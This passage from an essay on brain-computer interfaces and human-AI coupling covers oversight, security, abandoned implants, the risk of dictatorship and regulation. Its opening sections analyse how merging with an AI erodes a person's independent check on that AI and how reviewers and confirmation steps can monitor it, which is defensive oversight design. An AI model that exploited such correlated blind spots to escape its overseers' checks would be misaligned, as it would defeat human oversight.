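Critics of merging have a more basic objection than lost skill. Someone whose judgement runs partly on a system can't serve as a separate check on it, however careful she is, because the same fault can produce both the system's mistake and her failure to notice it. Mitchell and colleagues make a related point about ordinary software, that people in the loop are useful only if they can "independently see into" it.

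Suppose a hospital pharmacist reviews 1,000 prescriptions written by an AI system, and 50 of them contain a dangerous mistake. Working alone, she catches 90% of the mistakes and misses five. Then she gets an exocortex that runs on the same AI. For 60% of the prescriptions, including 30 of the 50 dangerous ones, it supplies the drug facts that she seems to remember. In those cases she makes the same mistake as the AI, so she misses all 30. She catches 18 of the other 20. She now misses 32 dangerous prescriptions instead of five, and she feels as thorough as before.

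Supporters of merging can rightly reply that no overseer is completely independent. A pilot relies on the aircraft's own instruments to judge how it is flying, and an auditor starts from accounts that the company prepared. But airliners also carry backup instruments with separate sensors, and auditors ask banks to confirm a company's balances. The pharmacist could similarly get her exocortex from a different company, with a model that makes different mistakes. The two models might still share some faults, especially if their developers trained them on similar data.

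A better reply is that an independent check is worth little if the checker can't understand what she is checking. If the prescriptions were so complicated that the pharmacist alone could catch only 30% of the mistakes, she would miss 35 of the 50. With the exocortex, she would still miss the 30 mistakes she shares with the AI. But if it helped her understand the other prescriptions well enough to catch 18 of the remaining 20 mistakes, she would miss 32 in total, slightly fewer than without it. The independence argument is therefore weaker where people can no longer judge an AI's work unaided. Even there, it would usually be safer to give the pharmacist a tool from another supplier on a screen, where she can see which facts came from it.

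The argument also depends on how much of a person's thinking the system does. It hardly applies to the prototype that connects a Neuralink implant to Grok, because the user still forms his opinion of the agent's work in his own brain. He faces a more practical problem, because his objection or an emergency stop may have to pass through the decoder. If the decoder turns "don't send it" into "do send it", his oversight fails even though he judged the work independently.

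### What a disabled user gains

Many people who use BCIs would find some of these worries odd. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay in favour of medical BCIs, points out that people who are fully aware but can't speak or move are badly off without a BCI. They describe their condition as a kind of imprisonment, and in surveys many report a meaningful quality of life once they can communicate. The essay compares using a decoder that reads from the motor cortex to repairing a broken wire between intention and action.

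The UCLA results support this point. Without the copilot, every movement of the robotic arm came from the paralysed man's own signal, but he failed every attempt. With it, he controlled a smaller share of each movement but could do something he had chosen to do (or would have chosen, outside an experiment), so sharing control does not seem to have reduced his agency. Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) quotes a team member who hopes that such devices will let people do daily tasks that now require constant help from carers, though the study did not test the device in daily life.

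Comparing the arm with a carer is fair, because a carer also has to work out what a person wants, sometimes gets it wrong, and may be in a hurry. If Nadia's carer brings her coffee every afternoon without asking, an arm that gets her choice right nine times out of ten gives her more say over what she drinks.

A disabled user can gain much more agency overall while giving up some control over each action. Checks are still needed, because someone with no other way to communicate has the most to lose from a mistake the decoder makes with high confidence. If a decoder wrongly reports that a man has agreed to an operation or a change to his will, he may be unable to correct it. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that tiredness, new medication or ageing electrodes can lead a decoder to assign high confidence to an output the user never intended. The benefit to disabled users does little to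 justify links for healthy people, who can already move and communicate without them.

### Confirmation, adjustable help and an outside reviewer

The simplest safeguard is to require the user's confirmation before the machine acts. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* describes a motorised arm sleeve that helped seven able-bodied people take a drink. The sleeve used a camera to guide its movements, but the user had to start each of the five stages, from reaching for the cup to letting go of it. Each start took about 2.1 seconds on average, which added roughly 11 seconds to the whole drink. That delay seems small, given that it gave the user five chances to stop.

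Like a veto, confirmation works best if the system asks for it only before actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as sending money. Where possible, the confirmation should use a different signal from the original command. If a decoder misreads one "no" in 20 as "yes", asking twice reduces the error rate to one in 400, provided the two errors are unrelated. But if the decoder's language model favours "yes" because users usually agree, the second answer may well repeat the first mistake. The drinking experiment tested eye movements as well as brain signals, and the eye signals were faster. Some paralysed people can't move their eyes reliably and would need another method.

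Asking a person to confirm a decision does little to protect it from influence, because by then they have already seen the AI's suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view first. Nadia could say "no, but I'd like to see him next week" before any drafts appeared. This takes a few seconds and gives her something to compare the finished message with.

Adjustable assistance lets the user set the weight *a* herself. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which a highly automated system did better than direct control by brain signals, but users preferred more control. They may have been willing to give up some speed for it, and a fixed setting would take that choice away. Nadia could use strong help with a heavy pan and very little when she paints. Regular sessions with the help switched off would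 also keep her in practice.

Engineers might prefer to let the software change the weight automatically, giving the AI more influence whenever the user's signal is weak. That would improve performance on most days, but the AI would take over when the user was least able to object. A safer rule is to stop the arm when the two signals clearly point in different directions and ask her which object she wants. With noisy signals from the scalp, this might cause so many false stops that the arm became useless. The rule is more promising for implants, which produce clearer signals.

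An outside reviewer can catch problems that the user can't. The device would keep separate records of Nadia's decoded signal, the AI's suggestion and what the arm did, so a clinician could find the movements in which her signal pointed away from the AI's goal for more than a second and check whether they were becoming more common. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes similar protection for stimulators that adjust their own settings. These devices can drift unnoticed from their tested behaviour. The software would have to stay within approved limits, any attempt to exceed them would trigger a clinical review, and doctors could restore an earlier version.

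The reviewer should not use the same AI to read the records or benefit when the user says yes. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether people catch them. Nadia could agree in advance that one draft in 50 would contain a wrong date, and that the system would hold that draft back if she missed the error. Her results would show whether she was still checking. But such tests monitor her attention as well as the software, and an employer could use the results against her.

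A reviewer is usually too late to stop a single bad movement, and can't tell for certain from a log what Nadia wanted. Her own account may also be unreliable, if people can come to believe they intended a movement because it was smooth. The reviewer would learn more from what she said she wanted before the arm moved than from asking her afterwards whether the movement felt like her own.

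## Who controls the shared computing, and can the person disconnect?

Confirmation steps and activity logs are software, so anyone who can change that software can remove them. A connected person's safety therefore depends on which machine does the computing and who controls that machine.

Marta, for example, lost her speech after a stroke. An implant records her attempts to talk, and a decoder turns them into a synthetic voice. One night the manufacturer updates the decoder. The new version is slightly faster but sometimes drops the word "not". In the morning a nurse asks whether she wants a sedative. Marta tries to say "I do not want it", and the voice says "I do want it". She hears the mistake, but she would normally use the same voice to report it.

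In 2023 a paralysed woman called Ann could speak through an implant only while a cable connected her to the equipment. Fortune (2023) reported that the system would have to become wireless and portable to be useful in daily life. A wireless link lets the user leave the laboratory, but other people's computers could also use it to connect to the device and update it remotely.

### Implant, own device or remote server

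| | Decoder on the implant | Decoder on a device Marta owns | Decoder on a remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data? | The manufacturer or a clinic, usually with special equipment at close range | Marta, anyone who can unlock the device, and the app's maker if the app uploads data | The company, perhaps its hosting provider, and anyone who breaks in |
| Who can change the decoder? | The manufacturer, often with a clinic's help | The app's maker, unless Marta can refuse or undo updates | The company, at any time and for all users at once |
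| Who or what can interrupt it? | A flat battery or a hardware fault | A thief, a flat battery, or the maker if the app has to check a licence online | The company, its hosting provider or a network fault |
| Whom can a government compel to give access? | Marta, her clinic or the manufacturer | Marta or the app's maker; police may also seize the device | The company, perhaps without Marta's knowledge |
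| What happens if the internet fails? | Decoding continues | Decoding continues | Marta loses her voice |

Running the decoder on the implant protects Marta best from outages and from other people's decisions. But an implant has to use very little power, because heat damages brain tissue, so it can run only a fairly simple decoder. The decoder is also hardest to repair there, and she might have to visit a clinic to remove the faulty version.

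A remote server can run a much larger decoder than a local device. The company can withdraw a bad version within minutes, but it can also send one to every customer overnight. If 5,000 people use the service, all 5,000 would wake up with a decoder that may leave the word "not" out of their sentences.

A laptop or phone is a reasonable compromise because it is powerful enough to run a good decoder and can keep the old version in case the new one fails. But even on Marta's own laptop, the company still controls her voice if the app installs updates automatically and stops working when it can't reach the company.

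A server in another country also gives a second government some power over Marta. In *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, Carter (2026) argues that people may come to think with interfaces and cloud platforms, and that a state controlling one of these "cognitive chokepoints" could use it for pressure or spying. Carter adds that even a well-regulated country such as Singapore imports its suppliers' security flaws when it relies on foreign chips or cloud services. The paper is an argument and gives no example of a state doing this through a BCI. A trade dispute could also cut her off from a foreign server without anyone intending to harm her.

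Real systems often divide the work. Christine Kenneally's 2021 New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes a seizure-warning system that used all three places, which the company NeuroVista tested in Australia. Electrodes on the brain and a unit in the chest collected the signals. A handheld device received them and gave the warnings, while computers in a laboratory identified the pattern of each patient's seizures. The laboratory needed about six recorded seizures to tune the system to one patient.

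A similar division would suit Marta. The company could train her decoder on its servers and send her the finished version to run on her own laptop. If she also used an AI agent on a remote server, as in Neuralink's prototype with Grok, she could still speak through the decoder during an outage, though she would lose access to the agent.

### Laboratory attacks and real patients

Security researchers have shown in laboratories that someone with radio equipment could read data from certain heart implants and nerve stimulators, or change their settings. Others have used EEG headsets to look for signs that the wearer recognises something. Rafferty (2021) cites an experiment in which a consumer device detected that people had seen a face before, although they couldn't consciously remember it.

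These demonstrations prove that the weaknesses exist, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an attack on a patient would succeed, since the researchers usually had the device in front of them or a volunteer who sat still. There doesn't seem to be a publicly confirmed case of anyone harming a patient by hacking a brain implant, possibly because few people have wireless ones and an attacker usually has to be nearby. Neither reason would hold if millions of people had implants that relied on the same servers. Rafferty lists password theft, blackmail and physical harm among the dangers that earlier researchers identified.

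For now, ordinary faults are a bigger problem. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications relevant to removing devices from the brain or spinal cord. Of these, 44 reported hardware faults, such as broken cables and sudden battery failure, as a reason for removing or revising a device.

Fixing a security hole can also be risky. In 2017 the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers. The agency knew of no patients harmed by hackers, but it warned that in rare cases the update itself could make a pacemaker malfunction.

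### Defences against a bad update

With authenticated updates, the manufacturer signs each update with a secret digital key, and the device refuses anything without a valid signature. This would stop a criminal from replacing Marta's decoder, but it wouldn't have stopped the faulty version, because the manufacturer signed it. A signature shows who sent the software and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the software works.

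To find that out, her laptop could test each new version before switching to it, by replaying stored recordings of sentences that the old version decoded correctly. Suppose the new version spoils one in 20 of them. The chance that a test of *n* sentences reveals the fault is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

A test with 20 recordings would catch it 64% of the time, and one with 50 would catch it 92% of the time. The test would work better if it included plenty of refusals and calls for help, since mistakes in those do the most damage.

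Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. This protects Marta's recordings from eavesdroppers while they travel from the implant to the laptop or a server, but not from the company if the company has the key. Carter points out that a device could be medically safe and properly encrypted and still manipulate its user. Processing the recordings locally gives better protection from the company, which can't misuse or lose data it never receives.

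Marta's implant only reads from her brain. For an implant that also stimulates, engineers can build a limit into the circuit that no software can exceed. The charge in a pulse is its current multiplied by its duration, so 2 milliamps for 100 microseconds delivers 0.2 microcoulombs. If the circuit can't store more than 0.3 microcoulombs for each pulse, neither a hacker nor a bad update can make it deliver more. A second limit would have to cap the number of pulses per second. However, a doctor can't raise these limits later for a patient who needs stronger treatment. The limits also restrict only the amount of stimulation, so a permitted pulse at the wrong moment could still affect someone's mood.

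Marta also needs a fallback that works when everything else has failed. The laptop could keep the previous decoder and return to it when she presses a switch with her cheek. The switch has to work without the decoder, because she would need it when the decoder has failed. Someone has to recalibrate the stored decoder from time to time, or it may no longer work when she needs it. If it fails too, she could spell out words by looking at letters on a transparent board while the nurse follows her eyes, though both of them would have to practise.

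### When the manufacturer fails

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received NeuroVista's implant in 2010, at age 49. It gave her about 15 minutes' warning before a seizure, enough time to take medicine, and she stopped having seizures. According to Kenneally's article, the implant was remarkably effective for three of the ten patients who completed the trial, including Leggett.

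NeuroVista spent 70 million dollars and then couldn't find more investors. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that the device would have to come out. The company would no longer be there to help if the battery ran out, a wire broke or the tissue around the device became infected.

Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* describes the removal of the woman's implant as forced. Vooijs and colleagues, who call her "patient R", report that she considered a second mortgage to keep it but consented to the operation. The two accounts are compatible because her alternative was to keep a device that nobody would maintain.

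Second Sight, an American company, left many more people in a similar position. Its Argus II implant gave blind people a crude form of sight by stimulating the retina with signals from a camera. *Orphan medical devices* reports that the company stopped production in 2019 and cut most of its operations in March 2020, leaving about 300 to 350 people without maintenance or software updates. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* puts the number at more than 350. After a corporate deal in 2023, users could again get some technical help and replacement external parts while stocks lasted.

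Barbara Campbell had used her Argus II for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was about to go down the stairs in a New York subway station, according to a story reprinted by Science Friday. A defunct Argus could also cause medical complications or interfere with MRI scans, and removing it could be painful or expensive, according to a warning quoted in Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business, leaving patients "in the dark"* (2022).

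Anders Sandberg asks what a company owes people whose bodies depend on its products (Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*). *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports one answer, a definition of abandonment that a group of specialists and other interested parties agreed on. The definition includes failing to provide reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of a device's labelled lifetime. Under this definition, Marta's manufacturer would abandon her if it closed in the third year of her device's ten-year lifetime without arranging replacement support.

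People in research trials are in a weaker position. Insurers can refuse to pay for a device's upkeep because it is still experimental, as *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes. *The ethics of explantation* cites a finding that most sponsors of brain-implant trials pay for neither removal nor a rechargeable battery. In *Consent in flux*, a study of 44 researchers and participants found no clear standard for whether people should keep their implants when a trial ends.

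Developers don't all agree that companies are to blame. In interviews for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer of an AI speech implant recalled how shocked a paralysed participant was to have to give up a brain-controlled exoskeleton after long training. Another developer called such cases a grey area, because participants agree to take part after being told many times that they may not benefit. But accepting that a device might not work is different from agreeing to give it up if it does. Better terms are possible. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* reports that a Dutch ethics committee asked a BCI team to offer free access after its trial, according to the patient's wishes.

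### Why removal may not restore the earlier state

Taking out an implant is another operation, with its own risks. Parts can stay behind, and the patient needs follow-up care, according to *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*. Vooijs and colleagues cite an average cost of $12,729 for removing one deep brain stimulator.

The brain may also have adjusted to the device. When brain stimulation stopped for some people with Parkinson's disease, their symptoms returned so severely that they nearly died in intensive care. Two patients had such a crisis because they couldn't afford an emergency replacement. The disease may also have progressed while the stimulator was suppressing its symptoms, leaving the person worse off without it than before the first operation.

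A device that only records can also be hard to give up. Leggett was confused, disoriented and anxious after her implant was removed, and described switching it off as "the beginning of a mourning period for me". Six years later she cried when Kenneally asked about it. Hannah Galvin, another patient in the trial, had hated the device and was greatly relieved to lose it. Some of Leggett's distress probably came from losing a treatment that worked, but years of relying on the device had also changed what life without it was like for her.

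Marta would have a similar problem. Before the implant, her sister could read the letter board almost as fast as Marta could move her eyes. After five years of fluent speech, both are out of practice and the sister has moved to another city. Removing the hardware wouldn't restore their skill or bring her sister back, and it wouldn't delete the recordings on the company's server or the decoder that the company trained on her brain activity.

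For these reasons, some ethicists want doctors to ask for consent before putting an implant in and again before taking it out, when the person by then knows what living with it is like.

### Rafferty's argument about lasting dictatorship

A company may abandon people who want to keep their implants, and a government might stop others from giving theirs up. Rafferty argues that brain-computer interfaces could make dictatorships permanent this way. Dictators often fall because people hide their opposition until they can act on it. A state that could read everyone's brain could find opponents before they spoke to anyone, and if it could also alter brain activity, it could punish disloyal thoughts as they occurred or make people feel loyal.

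Nuclear weapons would protect such a state from invasion. Democracies would still occasionally collapse into dictatorship, as they always have, but they would never recover. Over many centuries, every country would become a dictatorship, even if none conquered another.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Let *c* be the chance that a free country collapses into dictatorship in a given century, and *r* the chance that a dictatorship becomes free. In the long run, the share of countries that are free is:

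*r* ÷ (*c* + *r*)

If *c* is 20% and *r* is 40%, two thirds of countries are free. If BCIs reduce *r* to zero, the share of free countries shrinks by a fifth each century until none are left. But if a few dictatorships still fall, so that *r* is 5%, the share settles at 20%. That would be terrible, but permanent worldwide dictatorship requires an *r* of almost exactly zero.

Carl Shulman, the researcher who doubted that enhancement would arrive in time, objects that *c* could change too. Free countries could use the same technology to protect themselves. For instance, soldiers could swear to defend the constitution while a BCI that outsiders had inspected checked that they meant it. If this lowered *c* to 1% and *r* was 5%, then 83% of countries would be free. However, the same equipment would work just as well for a dictator who could choose the oath.

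### The probability estimates

Before the journal article, which leaves the numbers out, Rafferty estimated the chance of this outcome within 100 years by multiplying five probabilities.

| What would have to happen | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BCIs that can read and control minds become widespread | 70% | 85% |
| At least one government uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% |
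| Such dictatorships spread around the world | 5% | 10% |
| They reach nearly everyone | 90% | 95% |
| They last for as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

Rafferty started from a 2011 survey that gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and raised this to 70% because he expected BCIs to be easier to build. The other two figures are also judgements. For the 30%, he argued that dictators would have a strong motive, that 91 countries had non-democratic governments, and that BCIs, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare material such as enriched uranium that others could withhold. He set the third figure at only 5% because nuclear weapons deter conquest and a century is a short time for every major country to fall separately.

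He compared the total with Bryan Caplan's estimate of a 5% risk of lasting worldwide totalitarianism over 1,000 years, or about 0.5% per century, and concluded that BCIs would nearly double the risk. But Caplan had already said that brain scanning could help dictators, so the two estimates may partly overlap.

The first estimate now looks much too high. AI has advanced far faster than brain implants since 2011, and Shulman expects AGI to arrive before any BCI that could control a population. Governments would then face a very different world and might have easier ways to stay in power. BCI researchers' forecasts have also been too optimistic. In another 2011 survey, 64% expected BCI-controlled prostheses to be on sale within ten years, but Rafferty noted almost a decade later that they weren't.

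Rafferty called the cautious figures lower bounds, but they are guesses, and because he multiplied them, the total is very sensitive to errors in them. If the first is 20% instead of 70% and the third is 1% instead of 5%, the result falls from 0.85% to about 0.05%. He was moderately confident that his figures were right to within a factor of ten, but these values, which seem at least as plausible as his, lower the total by a factor of 17.

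Controlling a fifth of the people in a country of 50 million would require surgically implanting devices in ten million people, while only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted BCI in trials. Rafferty suggests that a government could instead take over devices that people had accepted voluntarily. This is more realistic, but it requires healthy people to want implants that can stimulate the brain.

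It is also hard to decode an unwilling person's thoughts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that decoding deep mental states takes a lot of cooperation and training from the user, and that muscle movements easily disrupt consumer headsets. A dissident could therefore interfere with decoding by refusing to concentrate during training or by clenching her jaw.

Even a decoder that was right 90% of the time would flag mostly innocent people. In a city of one million with 10,000 dissidents, it would flag 9,000 of them along with 99,000 loyal citizens. A democracy's courts couldn't accept that many false accusations, but a dictator might. People who believe a headset can detect disloyalty may be too frightened to plan any opposition, whether or not the headset works. This crude surveillance is therefore a more immediate danger than the perfect control Rafferty describes, though it would be much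 less likely to last forever.

Rafferty also considers defences, including an electromagnetic pulse weapon. It could destroy every implant in an area and free the people controlled through them, but it would also silence Marta and switch off her neighbour's brain stimulator. Hacking the state's implants could free people with less damage, but the encryption and signed updates that protect Marta from criminals would also protect a dictator's implants from rescuers. Whoever holds the keys to a secure implant controls it, so it is very important that users can hold their own.

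### Could mind-reading make treaties verifiable?

Shulman's idea that leaders could use BCIs to prove their honesty about an AI treaty also applies to agreements on weapons of mass destruction. Both kinds of agreement would be much easier to enforce if leaders could show that they had no secret programme. Officials on a joint AI project could likewise show that nobody was secretly changing its goals.

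A leader who wants others to believe her has a reason to cooperate, unlike a dissident. She might spend weeks training a decoder, and the lack of such training is one of the main obstacles to reading an unwilling person. Inspectors could also test many people, so even a mediocre lie test could distinguish a group that is all honest from one that is all lying. If the test is right nine times in ten and inspectors question 20 officials who would know about a secret programme, it should flag about two if all are honest and about 18 if all are lying.

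This works only if the errors are independent. A government could teach all 20 officials the same trick, or tamper with the scanner. It could also keep the programme secret from everyone the inspectors were likely to question, so that those people would sincerely deny it. Each side would have to trust the scanner, and neither would want to use one its rival had built.

Shulman thinks detecting lies or complex thoughts looks very difficult. Signals from the eye reach roughly the same parts of everyone's brain, but each person develops her own way of representing an idea such as "a hidden laboratory". A decoder trained while a leader truthfully answers questions about her childhood might not work when she lies about weapons. Verification needs far more reliable decoders than anyone has built, but a dictator could frighten people with one that barely works. Decoders may therefore become dangerous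 well before they are useful for verification.

### Design features that make coupling reversible

Marta can disconnect easily if she can stop the link herself, get by without it, and restart it later with someone else's help if the company closes. All three depend on choices engineers make long before anything goes wrong.

The person needs a switch that can stop the link without the decoder, the internet or the company's permission. Abruptly stopping a device that stimulates the brain may be dangerous, so the switch might reduce the stimulation gradually, following a plan from the person's doctor. In an emergency, it should still stop the stimulation at once if that is medically safe.

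To start again with another company, a user needs her own copy of the decoder, her recordings and a description of how the implant sends its signals. The manufacturer could leave the program code with an independent organisation that would release it if the company closed. Standard batteries and connectors would also help, because a user can lose the use of a working implant when nobody makes the part that plugs into it. These measures might have allowed another team to keep Leggett's device running, though they would not have given NeuroVista more money.

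An implant should be designed so that when a trial ends, the team can switch it off and leave it in place, keep supporting it, or remove it. The patient has a real choice only if the implant's materials are safe to leave in the body, a surgeon can remove it without much damage, and someone has set aside money for either course.

It is harder to design a link that a person can manage without, because that depends on what her brain and the people around her can still do. If a decoder reads her attempts to speak, her memory and judgement stay in her brain. If an exocortex stored her memories, disconnecting it could take them away. It could keep a copy for her to read on a screen, but reading about her wedding would not be the same as remembering it.

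Practicing without the decoder helps a person stay able to disconnect. Once a month, Marta could turn it off for an afternoon and use the letter board, while her nurse timed how long she took to ask for a glass of water. If it took twice as long as a year earlier and her health hadn't changed, she would know that disconnecting had become harder, even though nobody had changed the implant.

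## Should governments regulate human-AI coupling now?

Companies would have to spend money to build an off switch that works without their permission and to set up a fund for removing implants. Users get most of the benefit, so some companies will leave both out unless governments require them. Few people would object to rules this narrow. The dispute is over whether governments should also regulate closer forms of coupling before anyone can build them.

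### Reasons to act now

A company can withdraw a bad chatbot the same day, but withdrawing an implant requires surgery on each person, whose brain and habits may have adjusted to the device by then. Governments often regulate new products by waiting for complaints and then tightening the rules, which works badly if the first users can't reverse the effects. Opponents of new rules answer that this is why regulators already require clinical trials before a company can sell an implant. That answers concerns about bleeding and infection better than concerns about a slow change in someone's judgement, which a one-year trial of typing speed wouldn't measure.

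Competition could also put people who refuse coupling at a disadvantage. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good accountants who want the same promotion, worth 10 points to the winner. An implant gives its owner a 90% chance of beating a colleague who has none, but the surgery and its risks are equivalent to losing 2 points.

| | Ben has no implant | Ben has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has no implant | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 1, Ben 7 |
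| Ana has an implant | Ana 7, Ben 1 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

Ana and Ben each score higher with an implant, whatever the other does. So both get one and end up with 3 points instead of 5, although nobody forced them. A rule that stopped their employer from rewarding implants would leave both better off.

People who want to leave the choice to individuals can reply that the example treats the implant as useful only for beating a colleague. If the implant also let each colleague do work worth 3 more points to them, both would end up with 6 points, and a ban would make them worse off. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, because no implant yet makes a healthy person better at accounting.

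Ana might also be unable to afford the operation. Electronics usually get cheaper, but a surgeon's time doesn't, so implants may not spread the way phones did. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wants governments to make sure their enhancement policies don't worsen inequality. A ban could also worsen inequality, since rich people could travel to a country that allowed the operation.

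Another reason to act is that the same company may own both the AI and the interface. Musk controls both Neuralink and xAI, and OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs. The sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *MIND Act of 2025* (2025) warn that such combinations could leave users with too little control over their data and make manipulation more likely. A company that owned both could also let its implant connect only to its own AI. Competition law already covers some conduct like this, but enforcement can be slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in 2020 and did not win until 2024. In four years, an implant user could come to depend on the implant maker's chosen assistant.

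Finally, rules are easier to set before millions of people use a product. At that stage, however, governments don't know what harm the technology will do, and by the time they know, companies and users depend on it. Philosophers of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Smedley (2025) reports that investment in neurotechnology grew by 700% between 2014 and 2021, so the period when rules are easy to set may not last. But lawmakers who act early may guard against the wrong harm.

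### Reasons to wait

A law written in 2017 to control merging would probably have covered the implants Musk was then predicting, but it might have missed AI agents, which hardly anyone was discussing. Full merging is still speculative, and nobody can specify what a company would have to do to make it safe. Supporters of regulation can answer that a law doesn't have to mention merging. Neuralink has already connected an implant to an AI agent, and lawmakers could write rules for that arrangement today.

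New rules could also delay treatment. People with ALS typically live for two to five years after their symptoms begin, so if a rule delayed a speech implant by one year, many of them would lose much of the time in which they could have used it, and some would die before it arrived. Lawmakers could avoid most of this harm by exempting medical devices, but patients would then go without protections they need as much as anyone, since it was patients whose implants lost their manufacturer's support.

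Opponents also argue that adults have the right to decide what to do with their own minds, just as most countries let them have cosmetic surgery or take up dangerous sports. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball adds that if an AI model were in direct contact with someone's brain, regulating the model might be more like regulating writing or thought than regulating aircraft. He doubts that any government has the moral authority to do this, and advises readers to picture their actual government rather than an ideal one.

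This is a strong argument against a law that bans people from connecting themselves to AI, but a much weaker one against a law that stops a company from changing someone's decoder without consent, because the second law protects the person's decision. Ball himself wants the state to protect people who opt out, whether for medical, family or religious reasons.

State power over brain technology is itself a danger, and Rafferty's argument about permanent dictatorship is the most dramatic version of this concern. A more immediate problem is that safety rules can create records. If the law required every implant to log its user's decoded signals for an outside reviewer, the police could ask for the log. Ball asks what subpoenas and search warrants should look like once such data exists.

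But even if a government passes no laws on brain data, companies will keep recordings, and officials can demand them under general powers or buy them. Both sides therefore have reason to support regulation that limits the state's own use of brain data. The MIND Act would require federal agencies to follow binding guidance when they buy or operate neurotechnology that handles neural data. UNESCO wants governments to rule out using neurotechnology for social control.

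Opponents have good arguments against a general law on merging, but those arguments are weak against narrow duties for companies that already sell or test devices. Their remaining objection is that existing law makes even these duties unnecessary.

### What existing law covers

Laws can govern brain data, the safety of a device, its influence on people's decisions, or the AI agent it connects to. Most existing rules deal with brain data and device safety.

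| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Data | Device safety | Influence on decisions | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopted November 2025; not binding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in general terms |
| Chile's constitution | In force since 2021; detailed law pending when last reported | Yes | In general terms | In principle | No |
| US state laws on neural data | In force in four states; Delaware follows in January 2027 and Vermont in January 2028 | Yes | No | Only through limits on data use | No |
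| US MIND Act | Bill, in committee when last reported | Study | Study of security | Study | Study |
| US device approval | In force | Mainly security | Yes | Only as a safety problem | Only its effect on the device |
| EU AI Act | Ban on manipulation in force; oversight duties for high-risk systems not yet | Mostly left to privacy law | Partly | Yes, if harm is significant | Partly |
| China's BCI rules | Device approval in force; ethics guidelines since 2024 | Guidelines and general privacy law | Yes | Guidelines | Left to general AI rules |

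### Laws on brain data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had proposed the change, then sued the American company Emotiv over data its consumer EEG headset had collected from him. In August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to erase the data, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

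The ruling shows that a person can use such a right to win against a foreign company, but it doesn't settle much beyond the recordings themselves. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that the constitution doesn't specify how far protection extends once software has turned brain activity into a score or profile. A bill to fill in the details had passed the Senate but was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026.

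Colorado was one of the first US states to pass a law on neural data. Its governor signed the law in April 2024, and only one legislator in either chamber voted against it, according to Collins (2026) in *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*. California, Connecticut and Montana also have such laws. The law firm Cooley counts Vermont as the fifth state in *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). Delaware's governor signed a bill on 2 September, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, making Delaware the sixth.

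Vermont's law is among the stricter ones. A company may process neural data only if the consumer has clearly agreed and the processing is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the data was collected. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement. A company that collects EEG data for a meditation app therefore can't simply pass it to an advertiser. Cooley considers it an open question whether the company could train its own AI on the data to improve the app. Consumers can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general.

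States define neural data differently. Vermont's definition covers the brain and spinal cord but not the nerves in the rest of the body. Meta sells a wristband that, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain, picks up electrical activity in the forearm muscles and turns it into commands. Its recordings probably wouldn't count as neural data in Vermont, though they can reveal which movement someone is trying to make. Delaware's law extends to conclusions drawn from other data when a company uses them to reveal something sensitive, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* finds that legislators disagree about whether neural data is health data, biometric data, employment data or something new.

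A single federal law could end this confusion but might also weaken protection. The campaign group EPIC warns in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that the proposed SECURE Data Act would prevent states from passing stronger rules as technology changes. The MIND Act wouldn't block stronger state rules, but it wouldn't put any direct duties on companies either. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, a year and up to $10 million to study the subject, including when data should stay on a local device. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's entry *MIND Act of 2025*. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

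### Laws on devices, influence and agents

The FDA must approve a high-risk implant before a company can sell it in the United States, and must review later changes that could affect its safety or effectiveness. The agency can also approve a plan for certain software changes in advance. Makers of connected devices must show how they will deal with security flaws. Injured patients can sometimes sue, but a 2008 Supreme Court decision bars many kinds of claim over devices that went through the FDA's full approval process, which makes the quality of the original review even more important for those patients.

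China's medical regulator also has to approve implants. The science ministry's 2024 ethics guidelines go beyond physical safety. They advise researchers to avoid BCIs that replace or weaken human decision-making until the technology is shown to be better than people and society accepts it. This advice is unusually close to the worry about merging, but evidence that an AI outperforms people wouldn't reassure someone who fears losing control to a superhuman AI.

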